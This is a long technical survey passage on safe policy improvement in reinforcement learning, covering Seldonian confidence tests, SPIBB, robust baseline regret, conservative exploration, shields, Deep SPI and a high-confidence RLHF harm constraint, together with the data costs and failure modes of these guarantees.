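Thomas applied the strict bound to a new policy for choosing which advertisements to show visitors to a website, using 100,000 episodes logged under an older policy. The older policy had an observed click rate of 0.432%. The new policy's rate, estimated from the log, was 0.484%, with a 95% lower bound of 0.447%. Because that lower bound was above the older policy's rate, the new policy would have passed. Thomas treats 0.496% as the new policy's true click rate.

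### Repeated improvements

Most users want to keep improving a policy, so Thomas and colleagues also designed a repeating version called Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, starting with only the initial one. In each round it runs the listed policy with the highest predicted performance, adds a fifth of the new episodes to the search set and the rest to the test set, and proposes and tests one candidate. If the candidate passes and its predicted performance is higher than that of every policy on the list, the algorithm adds it to the list and empties the test set.

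Each round has its own error allowance of δ, so over k rounds the probability of approving at least one policy below the minimum is at most kδ. The 2015 paper printed 2δ by mistake, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after twenty, when it no longer provides any guarantee.

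The true probability may be much lower. If the rounds were independent, the limit after ten would be about 40%, but the rounds share search data, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown the 40% limit applies. To limit the total to 5% over ten rounds, a user can set δ to 0.005 in each. In the worked example, the candidate would then need about 126 test returns instead of 52.

The choice of minimum performance also matters more over many rounds of improvement. Thomas and colleagues kept the minimum at the estimated performance of the initial policy, so a later policy could be worse than the one it replaced and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as it was no worse than the initial policy. The user can prevent this by raising the minimum after each improvement, although a higher minimum is harder to meet.

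Emptying the test set wastes data, so Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps all the old test data. This breaks the proof because the result of the first test determines which policy runs next, and therefore which episodes the next search uses. The first test set has then influenced the second candidate, and using it again to judge that candidate is like forming a hypothesis from an experiment and then citing the same experiment as confirmation.

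Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, because most of the influence passes through a single yes-or-no result in each round. They also expect the strict bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the bias. They prove neither claim, and even with the strict bound, the exact guarantee for Daedalus2 holds only until the policy first changes.

Daedalus2 was tested on mountain car, the advertising problem and a small grid on which an agent had to reach the opposite corner. The allowed rate of error, meaning approval of a policy below the minimum, was 5%. No errors occurred on the grid or the advertising problem, and the error rate on mountain car was below 0.6% for every version. These results support the view that reusing test data does little damage.

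These results are less impressive than they look. The advertising experiment had only ten runs, and a method that failed in 5% of runs would have a 60% chance of no failures in ten. The initial policies also left plenty of room for improvement, so most candidates were probably better than the baseline, which would have given the test few chances to accept a bad one.

Daedalus2, which changes the policy repeatedly, also learned faster than a method that changes it only once. On mountain car, with 200 episodes and an approximate bound, a single change produced an average performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86 because each improved policy collected more useful data about even better policies.

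### Limits on other kinds of harm

The same test works for any outcome that the user can score, such as low blood sugar in the insulin study. The Seldonian framework states the requirement as

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is again the policy that the algorithm returns, and g is positive when a policy is unacceptable. Setting g(π) = J(π₀) − J(π) gives the performance guarantee again. Thomas and colleagues accordingly described the earlier methods in 2019 as Seldonian algorithms limited to one definition of harm, a drop in the main objective.

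For a heating controller, the user could score a day as −1 if the house falls below 17 °C and 0 otherwise. The algorithm would then have to show, from the log, that a new policy doesn't make such days more common. A user can set several limits, each with its own δ. If two limits must hold together with probability 1 − δ, the designer can allow each a failure probability of δ/2.

The more common way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the objective, but this adds a hyperparameter, the weight of the penalty. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues illustrated the difficulty by predicting job applicants' aptitude from résumé scores, an artificial task that involves no policy. A standard line-fitting method rated one group of applicants too low on average and the other too high. The two average errors differed by 0.67 on a scale of roughly −3 to 3, and the gap persisted even with unlimited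 data.

Reducing the average gap to 0.1 took a penalty weight of about 4.9. With half that weight the gap was much larger than 0.1, and with double the weight the predictions were less accurate than necessary. Thomas and colleagues found the right value by simulating many datasets, which an ordinary user couldn't do. With a Seldonian algorithm the user sets the largest acceptable gap directly, in the units of the predictions, and the algorithm returns no solution if it can't show that the gap is small enough.

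In tests on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

### A test for harmful answers from language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the Seldonian test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Developers often train these models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Chittepu and colleagues used two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness.

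HC-RLHF trains a candidate policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit. The candidate then answers a separate set of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If a t-based upper bound on the average cost is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

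This test doesn't need importance sampling, because a language model can answer test prompts before anyone uses it, whereas a dosing policy can't be tried without treating patients. The test therefore avoids the problem of enormous weights, but its result depends on how well the cost model detects harm.

The pessimistic estimate used in training contains two hyperparameters, both multipliers, which Chittepu and colleagues set to 4 and 2 after trying different values. The final test limits the damage from a bad choice. Multipliers that are too low would produce more candidates that fail it, and multipliers that are too high would probably produce a less helpful model.

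The main check of the guarantee used 30 training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with δ = 0.1. None of the 30 resulting models exceeded the cost limit on a large set of new prompts. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in 30 runs only 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the failure rate stayed within the 10% limit. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment did not show whether the test can catch a bad model.

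Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the estimated cost during training but has no final test. The researchers used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. They set the cost limit at 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower numbers are stricter. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers did only one run per limit, so the results don't establish a failure rate for either method.

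The extra caution didn't seem to make the model less helpful. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful on 55 of 100 new prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, with 15 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's answers more harmless on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties, but chance could explain that difference.

The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, so many harmless answers can offset one very harmful one. The zero point is also uncertain, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons between answers, and adding 5 to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged. They left out a training term from Safe RLHF's original cost model that raises the cost of harmful answers and lowers the cost of harmless ones. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't show by itself that most answers are harmless.

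### Scaling back a new policy instead of rejecting it

A test that can only accept or reject a policy may discard one that would be acceptable in a milder form. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to decide how far to move towards a new one.

The method limits the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the safe one. If the safe policy takes an action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time, the ratio is 6, and a cap of 2 would make the action much rarer. Lowering the cap brings the result closer to the safe policy, while a high enough cap leaves the new policy unchanged. The user specifies only how much risk is acceptable, such as the maximum share of proposed molecules that a laboratory can't make.

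Prinster and colleagues' method chooses the highest cap for which a conservative risk estimate is acceptable both at that cap and at every lower cap it evaluates. A cap that looks too risky therefore rules out every higher one, even if a higher one appears safe by luck. They point out that estimating the risk at every value and choosing the highest cap that looks safe would favour estimates that happen to be too low. The same selection effect misleads an engineer who tunes from a log.

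Unlike the Seldonian guarantee, this one limits the expected risk, averaged over the data used to set the cap. An unlucky dataset can still lead to a policy that exceeds the limit, and the user doesn't choose a δ that bounds how often this happens. But the method can often use part of a new policy that a yes-or-no test would reject.

In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit sometimes led to better designs than a looser one, because the algorithm wasted fewer evaluations on designs that couldn't work. Prinster and colleagues also used a related method to limit the share of false claims in a language model's medical answers. This method kept more true claims than existing ones.

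## The case for keeping the new policy close to the baseline

A pass-or-fail test applies to a policy as a whole. Suppose a heating log contains plenty of data about mild evenings but little about cold nights. A learned policy that changes the heating for both may fail the test because of the cold nights, and the occupants then lose the improvement on mild evenings too. Some researchers therefore restrict the learning itself, so that the new policy departs from the baseline only where the log has enough data to support the change.

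Keeping the new policy close to the baseline limits the possible loss even if the learner's estimates are worthless. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, an episode has 100 decisions, and the new policy departs from the baseline in 0.1% of them. About 90% of episodes then unfold exactly as they would have under the baseline, so J can fall or rise by at most about 0.1. Conservative policy iteration and trust regions put a roughly uniform limit of this kind on each update. The methods below mostly use the data to decide where a larger change is acceptable.

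### Counting before changing anything

The best-known of these methods is SPIBB, which Laroche and colleagues designed for problems with a finite number of states and actions. It needs the log, the baseline policy and a threshold N, and it works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Build a model from the log, using the average reward of each state-action pair and the frequency of each next state.
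3. Wherever a pair's count is below N, copy the baseline's probability for that action.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated Q.
5. Recalculate Q for the new policy in the model, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The B's in the name stand for "baseline bootstrapping", which here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling data or updating one estimate from another.

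The following table adds counts to an example from Laroche and colleagues. The log contains 80 visits to one state, and N is 20.

| Action | Count | Estimated Q | Baseline | Unconstrained learner | SPIBB | SPIBB variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If this is the only decision in an episode, the estimated return is 2.6 for the baseline, 3.0 for SPIBB and 4 for the unconstrained learner. But suppose the 16 samples of action 4 were lucky and its true value is 0. Then the unconstrained learner's true return is 0, the baseline's is 1.8 and SPIBB's is 2.2. SPIBB still beats the baseline by 0.4 because it takes action 4 exactly as often as the baseline does, so the error lowers both returns equally.

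The variant in the last column may take a rare action less often than the baseline, but never more often. This usually helps, because the actions a sensible baseline rarely takes tend to be bad. But if action 1 is really worth 10, the baseline earns 3.5 and the variant only 3.2. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that the variant is safe.

For the main version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

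J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ, where ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − G.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return in absolute value, and G is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. The first term bounds how much the model's errors can distort the comparison between the two policies. For a fixed V, it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return.

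The permitted loss ζ is very large at practical thresholds. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 20 gives a first term of about 128, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million. Much of the term's size comes from the 2^S in the logarithm. Decision Points RL, an algorithm from 2024, considers changes only in densely visited states, and its bound doesn't grow with the number of states or actions.

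### Average runs and the worst 1%

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a problem of that size, a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent tries to reach the opposite corner but moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. For each log size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes, they generated 100,000 logs and measured the average performance of all the resulting policies and of the worst 1%.

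Unconstrained learning beat the baseline on average, but it fell well short of the best policy and sometimes did worse with more data. Its worst 1% of policies were very bad, sometimes even when the log was large, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them.

With a threshold of only 5, the worst 1% of the SPIBB variant's runs averaged above the baseline. The main version was slightly less reliable, and with low thresholds it could fall below the baseline on logs of 10 episodes. With a threshold of 20, both versions were safe, and on large logs they came close to the best policy.

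The comparison also included a version of the 2015 statistical test, which was nearly safe but improved the policy less. This was not a fair trial of the original guarantee. Laroche and colleagues set δ to 0.9, which allows a 90% chance of error, because that value gave the best compromise in their search. Their version also used the test data to pick the mixture with the best lower bound out of eleven, whereas the original tests a single candidate.

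SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the baseline is. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, unconstrained learning did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB made too few changes when logs were small. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal performance, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

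The theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a random policy collected it instead, SPIBB still beat its competitors but was not completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 episodes.

For problems with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a deep Q-network and replaced the exact counts with estimates based on how similar states are. A logged example of the same action in a state 0.3 away adds 0.7 to the count, and one in a state 1 or more away adds nothing. On a simulated helicopter, an ordinary deep Q-network did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem requires true counts in a finite problem and an exact solution of the estimated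 model, so it doesn't cover this version.

### Comparing policies in every plausible model

SPIBB's theorem builds on *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), by Marek Petrik, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Yinlam Chow. They consider every model of the environment that is reasonably consistent with the log, meaning that its transition probabilities and rewards lie within an error margin of their estimates. The margin is wider for state-action pairs with less data.

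One cautious approach is to choose the policy with the best return in its worst plausible model. Petrik and colleagues also considered a less pessimistic objective, the largest worst-case gain over the baseline:

maximise over π the minimum over plausible models M of [ J(π, M) − J(π₀, M) ].

Suppose there are two plausible models, a mild winter and a harsh one. The baseline earns 10 in the mild winter and 4 in the harsh one, and a new policy earns 12 and 5. The new policy earns at least 1 more than the baseline in either winter, even though its worst case, 5, is below the baseline's 10 in the mild winter. The second objective reflects this improvement because it compares both policies in the same model.

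The baseline always has zero gain over itself, so the policy that maximises the worst-case gain must have a worst-case gain of at least zero. If the true environment is among the plausible models, that policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. This guarantee requires an exact solution, which Petrik and colleagues proved is NP-hard to find, so no efficient general method is known.

They proposed an approximate algorithm instead. According to Laroche and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, it has no formal proof and assumes that the baseline's transition probabilities are known without error. If the baseline takes every action some of the time, this assumption removes all the uncertainty and the algorithm reduces to unconstrained learning. The algorithm also needs a final safety test to keep its guarantee. That test consistently failed in Laroche and colleagues'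 experiments, so they left the algorithm out of their comparison.

On the grid, the simpler approach of maximising the worst-case return produced policies that stayed in the middle, where the log had the most data, and did not head for the goal. With its safety test switched on, it returned the baseline policy for every log of fewer than 50,000 episodes.

### Exploring on a budget

An online learner can't avoid uncertain actions altogether, because trying them is how it learns. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit what exploration may cost. At every time t, the agent must satisfy

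expected total reward of the policies run so far ≥ (1 − α) × expected total reward of the baseline over t steps.

Suppose the baseline earns 1 per hour and α is 0.1. After 100 hours on the baseline, the agent has earned 100 but needs only 90. It can then spend 11 hours on a policy that might earn nothing, because 100 is still more than 90% of the 111 the baseline would have earned.

The calculation is harder when actions have lasting effects. An experiment may leave the house so cold that even the baseline earns less than usual for a while, so returning to the baseline doesn't immediately rebuild the budget.

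Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm handles this by planning one episode at a time. It finds the best policy under the most favourable model consistent with the data. It then adds a pessimistic estimate of that policy's return to the pessimistic estimates for all the policies run so far. If the total satisfies the condition, the agent runs the new policy; otherwise it runs the baseline for that episode. The model improves in both cases.

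The agent satisfies the condition at every step with high probability. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always running the best policy, grows as √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm on which the agent is based, has the same regret rate. The time spent on the baseline may also grow as √T, or only logarithmically if all episodes have the same fixed length. The main result assumes that the baseline's average reward is known and that every policy eventually visits every state.

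Garcelon and colleagues tested the constrained algorithm on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. Over the first 15,000 steps, the constrained algorithm never broke the condition at any α they tried. UCRL2 often broke it, especially when α was small, but approached the best policy sooner.

The tested version re-estimated the rewards of past policies with each new batch of data. This gave the agent a more accurate budget but invalidated the regret proof. The reward condition should still hold because the updated estimates are still pessimistic.

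The condition applies to the running total rather than to each policy, so after 1,000 good days, an agent with α = 0.1 could spend about 111 days earning nothing. A warehouse owner who cares about total profit might accept this, but a patient would not.

### Shields and neural networks

Recent work has extended these ideas to explicit safety requirements and larger problems, but the implemented algorithms usually lose some of the theoretical guarantees.

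SPIBB follows the baseline wherever data are scarce, so it can repeat dangerous actions if the baseline sometimes takes them. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to prevent this. They use the log to calculate a range for each transition probability, then use these ranges to calculate the worst-case probability that an action leads to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its target. The shield blocks any action for which this probability is too high and divides the baseline's probability for that action equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline.

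In 1,000 runs of each method on four problems, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one, at every log size.

The safety proof requires at least one sufficiently safe action in every state. Where none exists, the implemented version allows the least risky action and any others close to it, so the proof no longer applies. This can easily happen with small logs. In a problem with 800 possible transitions and a total error probability of 0.1, three observations of an action give a margin of ±1.27 around each estimated probability, which is too wide to exclude any value between 0 and 1. With 100 observations, the margin is ±0.22.

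The theorem's guarantee is also relative to the shielded baseline, so the final policy can be worse than the original baseline if the shield blocks useful actions. The guarantee would permit a very large loss anyway, because Galesloot and colleagues set SPIBB's threshold at 3 or 7.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to online learning with neural networks. The agent learns a policy together with a world model, a network that predicts rewards and next states. The model is only reliable in situations that the current policy visits, so a sudden change of policy can take the agent into situations where the predictions are wrong. The paper proves that the loss from such errors is bounded if no action's probability grows by a factor of 1/γ or more in one update, where γ is the discount factor. The proof also requires γ to be above 0.5 and the model to respond smoothly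 to small changes in the situation.

This limit is tight. With γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise from 10% to at most 10.1%. Even then, the permitted loss is large unless the model is extremely accurate. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the model predicts everything perfectly except rewards, which are off by 0.001 on average, the permitted loss is about 300 for an update that changes probabilities by up to 0.5%.

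Delgrange and colleagues ran an algorithm that replaces the strict limit with PPO's looser clipping, whose usual range is also about twenty times wider than the theorem allows at γ = 0.99. They point out that PPO has its own convergence guarantee. However, that guarantee assumes a finite problem and exact updates, so the safety bound doesn't carry over to their Atari agents.

Deep SPI nevertheless scored higher overall than PPO across 57 Atari games with added randomness. It also outscored a version of PPO that had the same kind of world model but didn't restrict how the model's training could change the policy. In a small maze, PPO's network treated two maze cells as the same because they looked alike, although they needed different actions. A table makes the same mistake when its cells are too coarse. Deep SPI distinguished them and scored about 8, compared with 4.8 for PPO.

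Another variant trained its policy entirely on experience generated by the world model, which is the use the safety theorem describes. Its median score was below PPO's.

### The closeness setting needs tuning too

The main objection to this approach is that it replaces one tuning problem with another. Someone has to choose SPIBB's threshold or the weight of a penalty, and researchers usually choose values far less cautious than their theorems require, such as SPIBB's thresholds of 5 to 20. A simpler method based on Petrik and colleagues' theory subtracts κ/√n from the reward of any state-action pair with n observations. For the grid, the theory gives a κ of about 100, but Laroche and colleagues found that 0.003 worked well, 0.002 was too weak to matter and 0.004 made the agent avoid the goal.

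*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* measures how much the strength of a penalty can affect a policy's performance. It uses TD3+BC, a batch algorithm that favours actions with high estimated values but penalises their squared distance from the logged actions. It also tests a sequence of four policies, where the first stays close to the logged actions and each later one stays close to the policy before it. Each policy gets a quarter of the total allowance for change. The table gives average scores over nine datasets from simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

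| Total allowance for change | TD3+BC | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

Weakening the penalty made TD3+BC fail on many tasks. The chain worked across a wider range of settings, but it also failed often at the weakest penalties. The researchers drew the boundaries between the three ranges after seeing the results. They also chose an allowance using two of the robots and tested it on the third, with mixed results. The study proves a lower bound on the chain's improvement, but the bound assumes that the value estimates stay fixed, and in the experiments they changed throughout training.

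The objection is weaker against SPIBB than against penalties. Raising SPIBB's threshold moves the policy towards the baseline, and a threshold above every count returns the baseline. An engineer who is unsure can therefore choose a high value and risk only a missed improvement. The κ/√n penalty has no such safe direction, because it steers the agent towards whatever appears most often in the log. On the grid, too large a penalty produced an agent that did worse than the baseline because it never tried to reach the goal.

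Even with a sensible threshold, staying close to the baseline doesn't protect against every other bad setting. Suppose a poorly tuned network ranks action 2 above action 3 in the earlier table. SPIBB would then give action 2 a probability of 0.7, and the return would be 2.3 instead of the baseline's 2.6. An unconstrained learner with bad enough estimates could choose action 1 every time and get a return of 1. The constraint makes the loss smaller, but unlike a test on separate data, it doesn't keep the chance of a loss below a chosen δ.

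A policy that stays close to the baseline is easier to test because its importance weights are smaller. In the table, SPIBB's largest weight is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, while the unconstrained learner's is 1/0.2, or 5. Over ten such decisions, the largest possible weight is about 4,800 for SPIBB and nearly 10 million for the unconstrained learner.

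## What the guarantees cost and when they fail

The main objection to performance guarantees is that the engineer has to collect more data before changing anything, and that the proof rests on assumptions a working system may not meet.

### How much data a test needs

The earlier testing example had returns with a standard deviation of 0.3 and δ = 0.05. If a candidate's true gain over the baseline is g, the number of test returns that gives it an 80% chance of passing is roughly

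n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.3 / g)²

where 1.645 comes from δ and 0.842 from the 80%. A gain of 0.07 takes about 114 returns, and a gain of 0.035 takes about 454, so halving the gain quadruples the data. If a fifth of the log goes to the search and each episode lasts a day, the wait rises from less than five months to almost nineteen.

Doubling the standard deviation also quadruples the data. Extra confidence is cheaper, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only about 60% more.

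Long episodes can require far more data. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random, and the new policy picks one of them 75% of the time. The average squared importance weight is then 1.25 for one decision, 9.3 for ten and about 70,000 for fifty, and the amount of data needed grows at roughly the same rate. Laroche and colleagues count this exponential growth among the main drawbacks of tests based on importance sampling. Synthetic data may reduce the need for real data, and *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to calculate confidence intervals using both.

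### Thresholds in theory and in practice

SPIBB, which copies the baseline where data are scarce, doesn't use importance weights. For a fixed range of returns, the number of samples it needs per state-action pair grows with the square of the horizon (1/(1 − γ)), so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data. Halving the permitted loss also takes four times as much. The requirement grows with the number of states too, which doesn't directly affect a test of reweighted returns. In theory, SPIBB suits long episodes in small, finite problems, while such a test suits short episodes with complicated states.

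SPIBB's guarantee requires far more data than is practical. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, returns of at most 1 and δ = 0.1, the original theorem requires about 100 million samples of every state-action pair to limit the loss to 0.1. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen et al., 2023) reduces this to about 21 million with a new proof for the same algorithm. The proof treats each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions: did the system move to state 1, if not, did it move to state 2, and so on. Bounding the error of a yes-or-no probability takes less data than bounding the error of a distribution over 100 states.

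Even so, Wienhöft and colleagues need more than 10 million samples per pair, which they call infeasible. Collecting them at one decision an hour would take over 450,000 years. Their result is more useful at the low thresholds people choose in practice. They picked such a threshold, calculated the very large loss it permits, and found the lower threshold at which their own proof permits the same loss. At that lower threshold, the algorithm began to beat the baseline with about half as much data on a 5 × 5 grid.

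*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap between the threshold the theory requires and the one that works best. Its test problem is Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. There are 25 positions and 5 actions, and the baseline scores about 30, against 43 for the best policy. SPIBB's theorem requires about 2.1 million visits to each state-action pair to limit the loss to 8 (the paper gives 1.8 million). A threshold of 7 visits performed best in the paper's search.

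They also tested two methods with bounds set to hold at least 99% of the time. A corrected version of Soft-SPIBB restricts changes to the policy more tightly where data are scarcer. DUIPI lowers each value estimate according to its uncertainty, and its bound assumes normally distributed errors. The baseline scored 29.5 in this test.

| Steps in the log | Soft-SPIBB, worst 1% of runs | Soft-SPIBB, guaranteed minimum | DUIPI, worst 1% of runs | DUIPI, guaranteed minimum |
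|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Neither bound failed in 10,000 runs, but Soft-SPIBB's guaranteed minimum was well below the baseline however much data it had. DUIPI's guaranteed minimum reached the baseline's level only with 100,000 steps, which is a lot for a problem with 25 states.

Taking small, uniform steps does not reduce the amount of data needed. When Thomas and colleagues applied the data requirements of conservative policy iteration to a 4 × 4 grid, the method needed more than 1,400 episodes to change the policy once.

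### The price of a refusal

A test can also reject a real improvement, as it often did with short logs in the insulin study. Suppose careful tuning produces candidates of which nine in ten are better than the baseline by 0.035 and the rest are worse by 0.035. With 100 test returns and the standard deviation of 0.3, a good candidate passes about 31% of the time and a bad one about 0.2% of the time.

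Compared with adopting every candidate, testing first lowers the chance of a regression from 10% to about 0.02%, but it also lowers the average gain from 0.028 to about 0.010. By this calculation, testing is better only when a loss counts more than about six times as much as an equal gain. It is plausible that losses count that much for insulin doses, but less so for advertisements.

A method that scales a policy back can avoid some refusals. Prinster and colleagues add that their method works on a policy someone else has trained, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can certify only the solution it returns.

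### Changing environments

Tests on logged data assume that the environment stays the same, but many environments change over time. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day for this reason.

Suppose a log covers six months. A candidate would have beaten the baseline by 0.10 in the first month, but its advantage would have shrunk by 0.03 each month after that. Its average advantage over the whole log is 0.025, so with enough data it passes the test. In the seventh month, when it goes into service, it is 0.08 worse than the baseline.

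*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) tests a forecast of the policy's performance instead of its past average. The method calculates the confidence interval with the wild bootstrap, which generates alternative histories by randomly altering the deviations from the fitted trend. In the example, a straight-line forecast would predict the loss of 0.08, and the candidate would fail the test. The method assumes smooth change, so it can't predict a broken sensor or a sudden new electricity tariff.

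### Unknown behaviour policies and missing actions

Importance sampling divides by the behaviour policy's probabilities, so small errors in them compound over successive decisions. Suppose the behaviour policy took an action 50% of the time, but the engineer recorded 45%. If the new policy always takes that action, its weight is inflated by 11% at each decision and by a factor of 2.9 over ten. A policy whose true performance is 0.2 then appears to score 0.57 and could replace a baseline that scores 0.55. Collecting more data doesn't correct the error and narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

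SPIBB is less fragile because it copies these probabilities instead of dividing by them. Simão and colleagues proved a safety bound for SPIBB in finite problems when the engineer has to estimate the baseline from the log. They also proved a bound for Soft-SPIBB, but that bound builds on earlier theory that turned out to be wrong.

The original 2019 safety proof for Soft-SPIBB assumed that uncertainty doesn't grow much from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues found a counterexample. If a state with N visits leads to n possible next states with equal probability, each next state has only N/n visits on average. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so on average it is at least √n times as high at the next step. With γ above about 0.71, two next states are enough to break the assumption. On random test problems of the kind used in the original paper, Scholl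 and colleagues found no case that satisfied the assumption with γ above 0.6. Soft-SPIBB often works well in experiments, but its original safety guarantee didn't hold.

Poor coverage does less damage to either kind of guarantee, because it usually leads to a missed improvement rather than a policy worse than the baseline. An engineer who tunes by comparing value estimates has no such protection.

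### Returns that are dependent or skewed

The corrected proof for Soft-SPIBB assumes that returns are independent, but returns counted from successive states in the same run rarely are, because they share most of their later rewards.

A test on whole episodes has the same problem if one day affects the next. Suppose each day's return has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day. A hundred days then give about as much information about the average as 33 independent days. A bound based on Student's t that should fail 5% of the time fails about 17% of the time. Treating each fortnight as a single return mostly fixes this but leaves far fewer returns to test.

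Rare disasters can break the approximate bounds even if the returns are independent. Suppose a new policy earns 0.9 on 99% of days and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.891, while the baseline always earns 0.895. The engineer can test the new policy directly, so no reweighting is needed. There is a 37% chance that 100 test days contain no disaster. Every return is then 0.9, and both Student's t and the bootstrap give a lower bound of 0.9. The chance of wrongly accepting the new policy is therefore 37%, not the nominal 5%. With the concentration inequality, the lower bound would be about 0.09 below the test average, so the engineer would keep the baseline.

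### Looking at the data more than once

A fixed-size test gives its stated error rate only if the engineer runs it once. Someone who checks a standard two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false positive. An engineer whose policy fails the test may be similarly tempted to change the learning rate and test again on the same data.

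*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) presents a method that lets an engineer check results repeatedly without weakening the guarantee. The method calculates upper and lower bounds for each policy on a fixed list, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the bounds hold at every moment. The engineer can therefore discard a policy as soon as its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. If the baseline is on the list, the engineer can replace it as soon as a candidate's lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound.

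The data needed to identify the best of m policies grow in proportion to

(log m + log log(1/Δ)) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the next best. Halving the gap therefore still takes slightly more than four times the data, while adding policies to the list costs little. Stopping early can also save a lot. In simulations, Molitor compared the method with a fixed sample just large enough to give a 90% chance of finding the best policy at a planned gap. When the true gap was two to three times as large as planned, the new method stopped 60% to 80% sooner on average.

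Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on reducing the spread of misinformation in Kenya and Nigeria, which had eight treatments and 15,292 observations. The method eliminated two treatments after about 1,000 observations but needed about 13,000 to eliminate the control, which is the natural baseline. Three treatments remained at the end.

The method applies to problems with one decision per episode, such as which message to show a user. The behaviour policy can change over time, but the engineer must know its probabilities, and the policy must have some chance of taking every action that a candidate would take. The method also requires the candidates' true performances to stay constant, so frequent checks can't replace a forecast of future performance.

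### What an intact guarantee still permits

Suppose every assumption holds, and the new policy in the disaster example earns 0.92 on ordinary days instead of 0.9. Its average is then 0.911, which is better than the baseline's 0.895. With enough data it should pass even the strictest test, although it still causes a disaster every hundred days. To prevent this, the user has to put a separate limit on disasters, and it takes a lot of data to show that a rare event has not become more common.

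The guarantee also doesn't cover outcomes the user didn't measure, such as high blood sugar in the main insulin experiment. Each update carries its own risk of failure, so weekly updates with δ = 0.05 allow an average of 2.6 harmful approvals a year.

### What defenders reply

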